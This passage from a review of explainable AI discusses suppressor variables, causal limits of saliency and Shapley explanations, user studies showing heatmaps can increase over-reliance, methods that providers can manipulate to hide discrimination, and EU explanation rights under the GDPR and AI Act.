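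- permutation importance, which shuffles a feature's values and measures the increase in error
- pixel flipping, a common faithfulness test

A few methods gave the suppressor a score of exactly zero. One of them, called Pattern, scores a feature by its covariance with the model's output, a measure of how much the two rise and fall together. In the instrument example, the output equals Y, so its covariance with X2 is 0. Wilming and colleagues attribute this result to the methods using statistics from the data as well as the model.

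The readable models that Rudin recommends have the same problem. A reader can see how X1 + X2 reaches its output, but one who takes its weights as a list of the things related to Y will wrongly include X2. Haufe and colleagues report the same mistake with models that add up a separate curve for each feature.

### The statistical association property

Haufe and colleagues want methods to give a feature a nonzero score only if the feature is statistically associated with the target. This is the statistical association property, and they consider it necessary for the main uses of explanations, including discovering new patterns in nature.

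The property helps prevent some false leads, but it is too strict to serve as a general definition of importance, because some features matter only in combination. Suppose x1 and x2 are independent, each equally likely to be −1 or 1, and Y = x1·x2. Knowing either input alone leaves Y equally likely to be −1 or 1. A method with the property must therefore give both inputs a score of 0, although together they determine Y. Haufe and colleagues themselves mention unknown interactions between genes as something scientists hope to find, and a method with the property could miss them.

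Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, accept that looking at one feature at a time isn't enough. They illustrate the difficulty with a patient who eats breakfast before a diabetes test:

glucose = 85 + 0.4 · carbohydrates + 40 · diabetes + noise

In this example, diabetes is coded as 1 or 0, and 15% of patients have it. Under the formula, a glucose value of 133 means about a 47% chance of diabetes after a breakfast with 60 grams of carbohydrates, but almost no chance after one with 120 grams, because the larger breakfast already explains the high glucose. Shapley values therefore count a large breakfast as evidence against diabetes, which someone could easily mistake for evidence that a large breakfast protects against the disease.

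Their remedy is to score each feature as if someone had set the other features to their values instead of observing them. Setting the glucose value by hand would break its link with both breakfast and diabetes, so breakfast gets a score of 0. Features that matter only together, as in x1·x2, can still get credit. But the method requires a diagram of what causes what, which the data usually can't supply, and with many features it requires fitting too many models. It doesn't suit raw images either, because a given pixel shows different things in different photos.

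### Treatments and protected attributes

The breakfast model also shows why a change that lowers a predicted risk may be useless as a treatment. Entering a larger breakfast into the model lowers the prediction, but eating a larger breakfast raises glucose by just enough to leave the prediction unchanged. Lowering glucose with a drug would lower the prediction, but in this example glucose is an effect of diabetes, so the disease would remain. An explanation can be right about the effect of changing the model's input and still be wrong about the effects of eating more or taking the drug.

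Protected attributes, such as sex or race, raise a similar problem. Suppose a hiring test underrates one group by 10 points, although the groups perform equally well at work. The most accurate model adds 10 points for members of that group, so an applicant whose true ability is 70 gets a prediction of 70 in either group. A saliency method will correctly show that the model uses group membership, but removing that input would make the predictions worse for the group the test underrates. Haufe and colleagues conclude that a high score for a protected attribute doesn't show what role the attribute plays. Whether such a correction is lawful is a separate question.

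### Reliable models and faithful explanations

Oh and Jin (2026) argue more generally, in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, that a scientist can't show that nature works as a model does just from evidence that the model's predictions match what happens and that an explanation matches the model. However good this evidence becomes, it doesn't include a comparison of how the model works with how nature works.

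The instrument example illustrates this argument. The model X1 + X2 always predicts Y correctly, and its weights describe it completely. But the model calculates Y from X1 and X2, while in the world Y and X2 produce X1.

Oh and Jin discuss three cases. In the first, from a published study, networks detected a viral infection in chest X-rays partly from the markers that show the left and right sides of the body. Swapping these markers between positive and negative images changed the output far more than swapping random patches of the same size, so saliency maps that highlighted the markers were faithful. The networks lost about half their performance at new hospitals, where the markers were no longer associated with the diagnosis.

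The second case is harder to detect. If sick patients lie in a different position from healthy ones at every hospital where researchers can test the network, more testing there won't show whether it responds to the disease or the position. Researchers have to separate the two, for example by finding a ward where every patient lies in the same position.

The third case is a model whose predictions always match nature. On positive inputs, the program that computes x1·x2 by multiplying and the one that computes it by adding logarithms would both pass every test of prediction. Each could have a faithful explanation, but at most one can work the way nature does.

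Oh and Jin argue that if causal knowledge is built into a model so that it can only work in the right way, that knowledge comes from the people who built the model, not from the explanation. They accept that explanations can suggest hypotheses, provided that theory, other evidence or an experiment gives some reason to take them seriously.

Their argument concerns causes and mechanisms, so it doesn't rule out statistical claims. Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, show how a good model can support such claims. In their example, a network predicts students' mathematics grades from many features, and a researcher wants to know how mathematics grades vary with Portuguese grades. The researcher can estimate this by averaging the predictions over students with the same Portuguese grade. Repeating the analysis with other models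 and samples showed that the estimate was fairly certain for Portuguese grades between 8 and 17 out of 20, but not outside that range. The estimate describes an association and doesn't show that improving students' Portuguese would improve their mathematics.

### The reply that the model really does use the suppressor

Defenders of saliency methods can reply that crediting X2 is correct if the goal is to explain what the model computes. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the right scores depend on the purpose. They compare Shapley values computed by replacing unknown features independently, which are true to the model, with values that account for correlations in the data.

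Chen and colleagues took a loan model and changed applicants' features in order of their scores. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with scores from the version that treats features as independent, because the version that respects correlations spread credit to features that the model hardly used. The version that respects correlations did better for a model of how leukaemia patients respond to drugs. When Chen and colleagues simulated a response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, that version found more of the 40.

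This reply settles the dispute about X2 for anyone who is debugging the model or wants to know how a different entry would change its output. X2 does affect the output, and a method that gave it zero importance would hide this. Haufe and colleagues say their example calls into question what it means for a model to "use" a feature, but the ordinary meaning is clear enough here.

Switching to the version that respects correlations doesn't settle the dispute about the world, because the suppressor, X2, still gets credit. Suppose Y and X2 follow standard normal distributions. When X1 = 1 and X2 = 2, this version gives X1 a score of 1.75 and X2 a score of 1.25. X2 adds nothing when it is the first known input, but it adds enough once X1 is known to receive more than 40% of the credit. An explanation can therefore be "true to the data" and still credit a feature that isn't associated with the target.

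### Tests with known answers

The reply also assumes that the scores are faithful to the model. To test whether scores reflect what networks learned, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026, *Feature salience*) trained convolutional networks to tell cats from dogs under three conditions. A translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats in the first condition, on half of each in the second, and on none in the third.

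The first group of networks clearly relied on the watermark. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.92 on photos like those they had trained on, but only 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. Yet with all five saliency methods, the watermarked area typically got about twice the average importance, whichever photos the network had trained on. The presence of a watermark in the test photo explained 45% to 67% of the variation in importance scores, while whether the watermark had been informative during training explained only 2% to 3%.

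Clark and colleagues conclude that conspicuous image features drive the scores more than suppression does. Some of the credit given to the watermark may still be correct. Networks trained without watermarks did slightly worse when half of the photos had one (0.87 against 0.90), so the watermark probably affected their outputs too. The study also discarded the signs of the scores, which can carry information about what a network learned. But a method meant to expose reliance on a watermark should have separated the first two groups of networks much more clearly.

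Other benchmarks test directly for suppressors. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) found that many popular methods performed poorly even on linear problems. *XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) extended the test to harder problems and compared 16 methods on three kinds of network. Its images contained T-shaped and L-shaped blocks, and the correct explanation was the location of the blocks. Some images had a smoothed background so that neighbouring pixels could act as suppressors.

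Explanations were usually worse with the smoothed backgrounds, and no method was best overall. When the blocks could move and rotate, a simple edge detector beat nearly every method on these backgrounds. Suppressors may not be the only reason, because the blocks also had less weight in the smoothed images for three of the four problems. Neither this benchmark nor the watermark study included transformers, so the size of the problem for transformers is uncertain.

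### Questions precise enough to settle

Haufe and colleagues recommend that researchers find out what users need to know, state it formally, and only then design a method. In the instrument example, different formal questions give different answers about X2:

| Purpose | Formal question | Answer for X2 | What can settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging the model | Does f(x1, x2) change when only x2 changes? | Yes | Running the model |
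| Finding a sign of the target | Does the distribution of Y depend on X2? | No | Data on X2 and Y |
| Deciding whether to keep measuring X2 | Does X2 help predict Y once X1 is known? | Yes | Data on X1, X2 and Y |
| Choosing a treatment | Would setting X2 to another value change Y? | No | An experiment or causal assumptions |

Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, point out that no single score can answer both the second and the third question. They describe how to answer each by training new models. To test whether a feature is associated with the target, researchers can compare a model that uses only that feature with a constant prediction. To test whether it adds anything to the other features, they can compare the full model with one retrained without it. If the models are the best possible under a standard measure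 of error, a difference in error shows that the association exists. These tests describe the data as a whole and don't explain individual decisions.

Whether a model misuses a protected attribute depends on what the rule forbids. If the rule forbids any use of the attribute, the hiring model fails, because changing only the recorded group changes its prediction. If the rule forbids different predictions for equally able people, the model passes, because applicants of equal ability from the two groups get the same prediction. Checking the first rule only requires running the model, but checking the second also requires a measure of ability that doesn't share the hiring test's bias.

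## Whether explanations help people and withstand an interested provider

Most people who receive an explanation will use it to make a decision, such as whether to accept a diagnosis, release a model or appeal against a refused loan, without ever collecting data or running an experiment to check it. On one view, an explanation is good if it improves that decision. Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, define explainability by the understanding it produces in a particular audience, so the same explanation can succeed with an engineer and fail with a patient. Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019), in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a review for the US military research agency DARPA, recommended measuring how well the person and the machine perform together, which experimenters have now done many times.

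### Decisions made with a model's advice

Adding an explanation to a model's prediction improves people's performance very little on average. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) is a meta-analysis of 33 studies, with 7,706 participants, in which people had to classify something correctly. People who saw a prediction and an explanation performed 0.09 standard deviations better than people who saw only the prediction (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). If results follow a bell curve, this moves an average person from the 50th percentile of the prediction-only group to about the 54th. Compared with no help at all, a prediction with an explanation improved performance by 0.52 standard deviations, so most of the gain comes from the prediction.

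Even 0.09 may be too high. In the studies Haag rated as having a low risk of bias, the effect was 0.05 and not significantly different from zero, while in those with a high risk it was 0.28. The effect was 0.11 for saliency scores and similar explanations and −0.02 for counterfactuals (with which Haag grouped anchors), but the differences between types of explanation were not significant.

Some individual studies found much larger effects. Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, ran two randomized experiments with people doing their own jobs. Workers at a Siemens factory each checked 200 pictures of electronic products for defects, and 113 American radiologists each checked 50 chest X-rays for lung lesions. Everyone saw a model's score, and half also saw a heatmap of the image areas behind the score. Balanced accuracy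 in the table is the average of the share of faulty cases and the share of sound cases that people judged correctly.

| | Workers, score only | Workers, score and heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Correct predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
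| Wrong predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

The heatmaps helped the workers in every way, without slowing them down. With heatmaps, 73% of the workers did better than the model alone. The radiologists found no more lesions with heatmaps, and their whole gain came from raising fewer false alarms. The figures imply that they cleared about 77% of the healthy X-rays with heatmaps and 68% without. They also overruled fewer of the model's mistakes, although Senoner and colleagues don't report whether that difference was significant. Heatmaps seem to have made the radiologists agree with the model more often, which improved their results because the model was usually right.

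One likely reason for the difference is that the workers could check what the heatmap pointed to. They had a picture of a faultless product beside the one under inspection, so a highlighted spot showed them where to compare the two. A radiologist has no picture of the same patient's lungs without the suspected lesion. The factory result doesn't show that the heatmaps were faithful, because highlighting the right spot would help a worker even if the model had reached its score in some other way.

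Studies of text have found the same tendency to agree with the model. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) tested explanations that included highlighted words in reviews. The explanations made people more likely to accept the model's advice, whether or not it was right, and didn't improve the combined accuracy of person and model. Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020) found that highlighting words in toxic comments didn't help people detect the classifier's mistakes.

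Written reasons can have a stronger effect than highlighting. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested several kinds of assistance for people checking facts. When the model was wrong, people who saw its judgement with evidence and reasoning did significantly worse than people with no help. Their odds of a correct answer were less than half as high, so a 70% chance of being right without help would fall to about 52%. When people saw only the judgement, or only material without a judgement, the decline was smaller and not significant.

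People may use explanations better if they learn afterwards whether they were right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human--AI synergy* (2025) reanalysed 74 studies and looked for synergy, where a person and a model together outperform the better of the two alone. Explanations were associated with positive synergy in studies that told people the correct answers, and with negative synergy in studies that didn't. The studies also differed in other ways, so this comparison doesn't prove that the feedback made the difference.

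### Predicting a model and finding its faults

Haag left out experiments that asked people to predict what a model would do, though these are closer to the purpose of local explanations. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps for images, including prediction experiments. Of the 47 studies that had a comparison group without maps, 55% found a benefit, 70% found no effect and 30% found harm. The percentages add up to more than 100% because many studies found different effects under different conditions. They also give every study equal weight, regardless of size or quality, and only about half of the 68 studies reported any statistical analysis.

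When people had to predict the model's output, no study found a consistent benefit. Müller attributes much of the variation to what the prediction required. Colin and colleagues asked people to predict a classifier's label in three settings. Maps helped people predict a classifier that relied on a spurious cue and learn how a classifier distinguished two very similar kinds of leaf. They didn't help people predict when a classifier would confuse two similar species of fox, probably because the maps for right and wrong answers looked almost the same. This fits Rudin's objection that a map doesn't show what a network does with the highlighted area.

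Explanations have helped people most with debugging. People shown saliency maps were more likely to report that a model relied on an artefact in the data and less likely to recommend a biased model for sale. Professional developers said in interviews that maps helped them form and test ideas about what a model was using. But in two studies by Adebayo and colleagues, people who saw the maps still didn't fully reject the biased models. Maps helped when a model had learned a spurious correlation, but not when its training labels were wrong or its weights had been reset, because people then looked at the predicted labels and ignored the maps. Some developers stopped looking for other faults after finding one plausible fault from a few examples.

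Maps rarely helped people, even experts, classify the images themselves. In one medical study, maps led doctors to see disease in images that showed none. In another study, maps made people agree more often with the model's low-confidence predictions and less often with its high-confidence ones.

So a saliency map is more useful to someone looking for faults in a model than to someone relying on its advice. Müller also reports that automated measures of a map's quality, including its faithfulness, generally did not predict how much the map helped people. The tests in earlier sections are therefore limited evidence of usefulness. Most of the networks in these studies were convolutional, so there is less evidence on transformers.

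### When methods disagree

A developer who uses more than one explanation method often gets conflicting answers. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) named this the disagreement problem in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They interviewed 25 data scientists, and 84% said they ran into it in their daily work.

The interviewees described several kinds of conflict, which the researchers turned into measures. Suppose one method lists income, debts and age, in that order, as the three most important features in a loan refusal, and another lists income, age and savings. Two of the three features match, so their feature agreement is 2/3. Only income is in the same position on both lists, so their rank agreement is 1/3. If the methods agree that income counted against the applicant but disagree on whether age counted for or against them, their sign agreement is also 1/3.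 Krishna and colleagues compared six methods, including LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, on tables, text and images, and found that the methods often disagreed by these measures.

They then showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked how they would choose. Most had no principled way to decide and went by a method's popularity, how recent it was, or which explanation fitted their own intuition. Choosing by intuition tests whether an explanation is plausible, not whether it is faithful to the model.

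Some disagreement between methods is legitimate because they answer different questions, as the gradient and Integrated Gradients do for the small model. But a loan applicant who receives one list of reasons cannot know that an equally respectable method would have produced a different list.

### A provider who wants a harmless explanation

Unlike in the cases discussed so far, the provider and the recipient of an explanation can have opposing interests. For example, a lender facing a discrimination claim might prefer an explanation that leaves out the applicant's neighbourhood. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) study such cases in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*.

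The simplest way for a provider to get a convenient explanation is to choose the method that gives one. Bordt, Finck and colleagues point out that the provider usually picks the method, its settings and the comparison data, and that there is no agreed correct answer that could show the choice to be wrong. In the small model, a provider who wants to play down x1 can halve its share of the credit by moving the Integrated Gradients baseline from (0, 0) to (1, 0), and can defend either baseline equally well.

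A provider can also build a model whose explanations mislead, as *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated. LIME and SHAP both probe a model with artificial variations of an input, many of which look unlike any real case. A model that can recognise these variations can apply harmless criteria to them and different criteria to real people. In one test, a classifier based its decisions about real defendants entirely on race, but the explanations mostly attributed those decisions to features that had no bearing on them. LIME's explanations hid the role of race more completely than SHAP's did.

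Gradient-based methods don't need artificial variations, but they have a similar weakness. Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, proved that a provider can change a model's gradients almost arbitrarily without changing its outputs on real data. This is possible because real data usually fill only a small part of the input space, and the gradient also depends on what the model does just outside that part.

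The small model shows how this works. Suppose that x1 is exactly twice x2 in every real case, as it is at (2, 1), and replace the model with

g(x1, x2) = x1·x2 − (x1 − 2·x2)

The expression in brackets is zero for every real case, so g gives the same outputs as x1·x2 on those cases. But its gradient at (2, 1) is (0, 4) instead of (1, 2), so x1 appears not to matter. Adding the bracket instead of subtracting it gives (2, 0), which makes x2 appear irrelevant. These gradients are correct for the altered models, so an expert who recalculated them would find no error.

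Anders and colleagues also propose a defence: keep only the part of the gradient that points along the real data. When x1 and x2 rise together in the direction (2, 1), the output of all three models changes at the same rate of 4, so this removes the manipulation from the explanation. But an auditor has to know where the real data lie, which is hard to establish for photos or text and may require data that only the provider has.

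Neither trick protects a provider from every test. An auditor who could submit pairs of realistic applications that differ only in the applicant's race would probably catch the classifier of Slack and colleagues, because it has to discriminate on realistic inputs to discriminate at all. Bordt, Finck and colleagues similarly conclude that examiners who can query the model freely should test it directly, and that they then hardly need the provider's explanations.

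### Checking explanations without access to the model

Applicants and consumer groups usually have much less access. They see the decisions and explanations that people received and can pool them to look for contradictions. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) asked in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* how many cases such a group would need.

In their framework, an explanation is a region around the applicant and a simple rule that is supposed to match the model's decisions there. For example, the region might be people with similar jobs, debts and savings, and the rule might be that the lender refuses anyone among them who earns less than €30,000. To check this, the group needs other people in the region. If one of them earns €25,000 and got the loan, the explanation is wrong for at least that person.

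But such people may be extremely rare. Suppose an application has 20 independent features, with values spread evenly, and each explanation covers half the range of every feature. A random applicant then falls inside a given region with a probability of 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million. If 1,000 applicants pooled their explanations, they could expect to find about one case of an applicant falling inside another's region, which is too few to show whether the lender's explanations are generally true. Real features are correlated, so the probability would be higher, but it would still shrink quickly as features were added.

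Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that this difficulty is unavoidable in their framework. The smaller the share of people each explanation covers, the more cases any auditor needs, and with many features the number can become impossibly large. A provider could then invent its explanations with little risk that customers would notice. Explanations that cover more people are easier to check, but a simple rule is less likely to hold for a complicated model over a wide region. Saliency maps are even harder to check, because they usually come with no region or rule that anyone could compare with another person's decision.

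### What European law requires

Two European laws give people a claim to an explanation, and a third set of rules concerns the businesses that use AI systems.

The older right, in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), lets people subject to certain automated decisions demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in February 2025, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of the agency's automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an understandable account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula or a description of every step wouldn't be enough. The Court suggested that telling her to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result could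 be enough.

That suggestion describes something close to a counterfactual. If the company has run its model on the changed record, its answer is true but may still be selective. For example, if changing either the customer's income or their address would have reversed the decision, a lender could mention only income and hide the effect of address, which the customer would most want to know about.

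The newer right is in Article 86 of the EU's AI Act. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* page, it covers decisions based on the output of most of the high-risk systems in the Act's Annex III, which includes credit scoring and recruitment. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and they consider those effects harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can demand clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken". The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. An opinion piece from AlgoSoc argues that its practical effect may therefore be limited, because it overlaps with the GDPR.

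Article 13 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the businesses that use them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires human overseers who can interpret the output correctly and are aware of the tendency to rely on it too much.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 to postpone some of its rules, partly because technical standards were late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the high-risk systems in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 86 isn't among the postponed provisions in the amended text that Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces, so it has formally applied since 2 August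 2026. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk were postponed, so it is unclear whether anyone can rely on Article 86 before December 2027.

| Legal demand | Applies from | What a local explanation can contribute |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR: how different data would have changed the result | Already in force | A counterfactual that the provider has run on the model can meet this |
| GDPR: the procedure and principles actually applied | Already in force | Part of the answer at most, and only if the explanation is faithful |
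| AI Act, Article 86: the main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026, with the doubt above | A sufficient reason or a tested counterfactual helps; a saliency map alone is weak evidence |
| AI Act, Article 86: the system's role in the procedure | The same | Nothing, because this depends on how staff used the output |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14: output that people can interpret and oversee | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Possibly a useful tool, if tests with the actual users show that it doesn't increase over-reliance |

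The user studies matter most for the last row. Radiologists who saw heatmaps overruled fewer wrong predictions, so a hospital that added heatmaps to meet Article 14's oversight requirement could weaken oversight instead.

*Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge decisions effectively, not just describe them. A tested counterfactual can enable an applicant to challenge a decision based on a factual error, such as counting a debt they have already repaid. It can't show that a lender treats two groups equally, because that is a claim about many decisions, and the lender chooses which facts about each one to disclose.

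For such a claim, another part of the Dun & Bradstreet ruling may be more useful than the explanation itself. Companies often refuse to disclose how a model works because it is a trade secret. The Court held that a company must then give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much the customer may see. If that information includes access to the model, the authority can run its own tests on realistic pairs of applications instead of trusting an explanation that the company chose.
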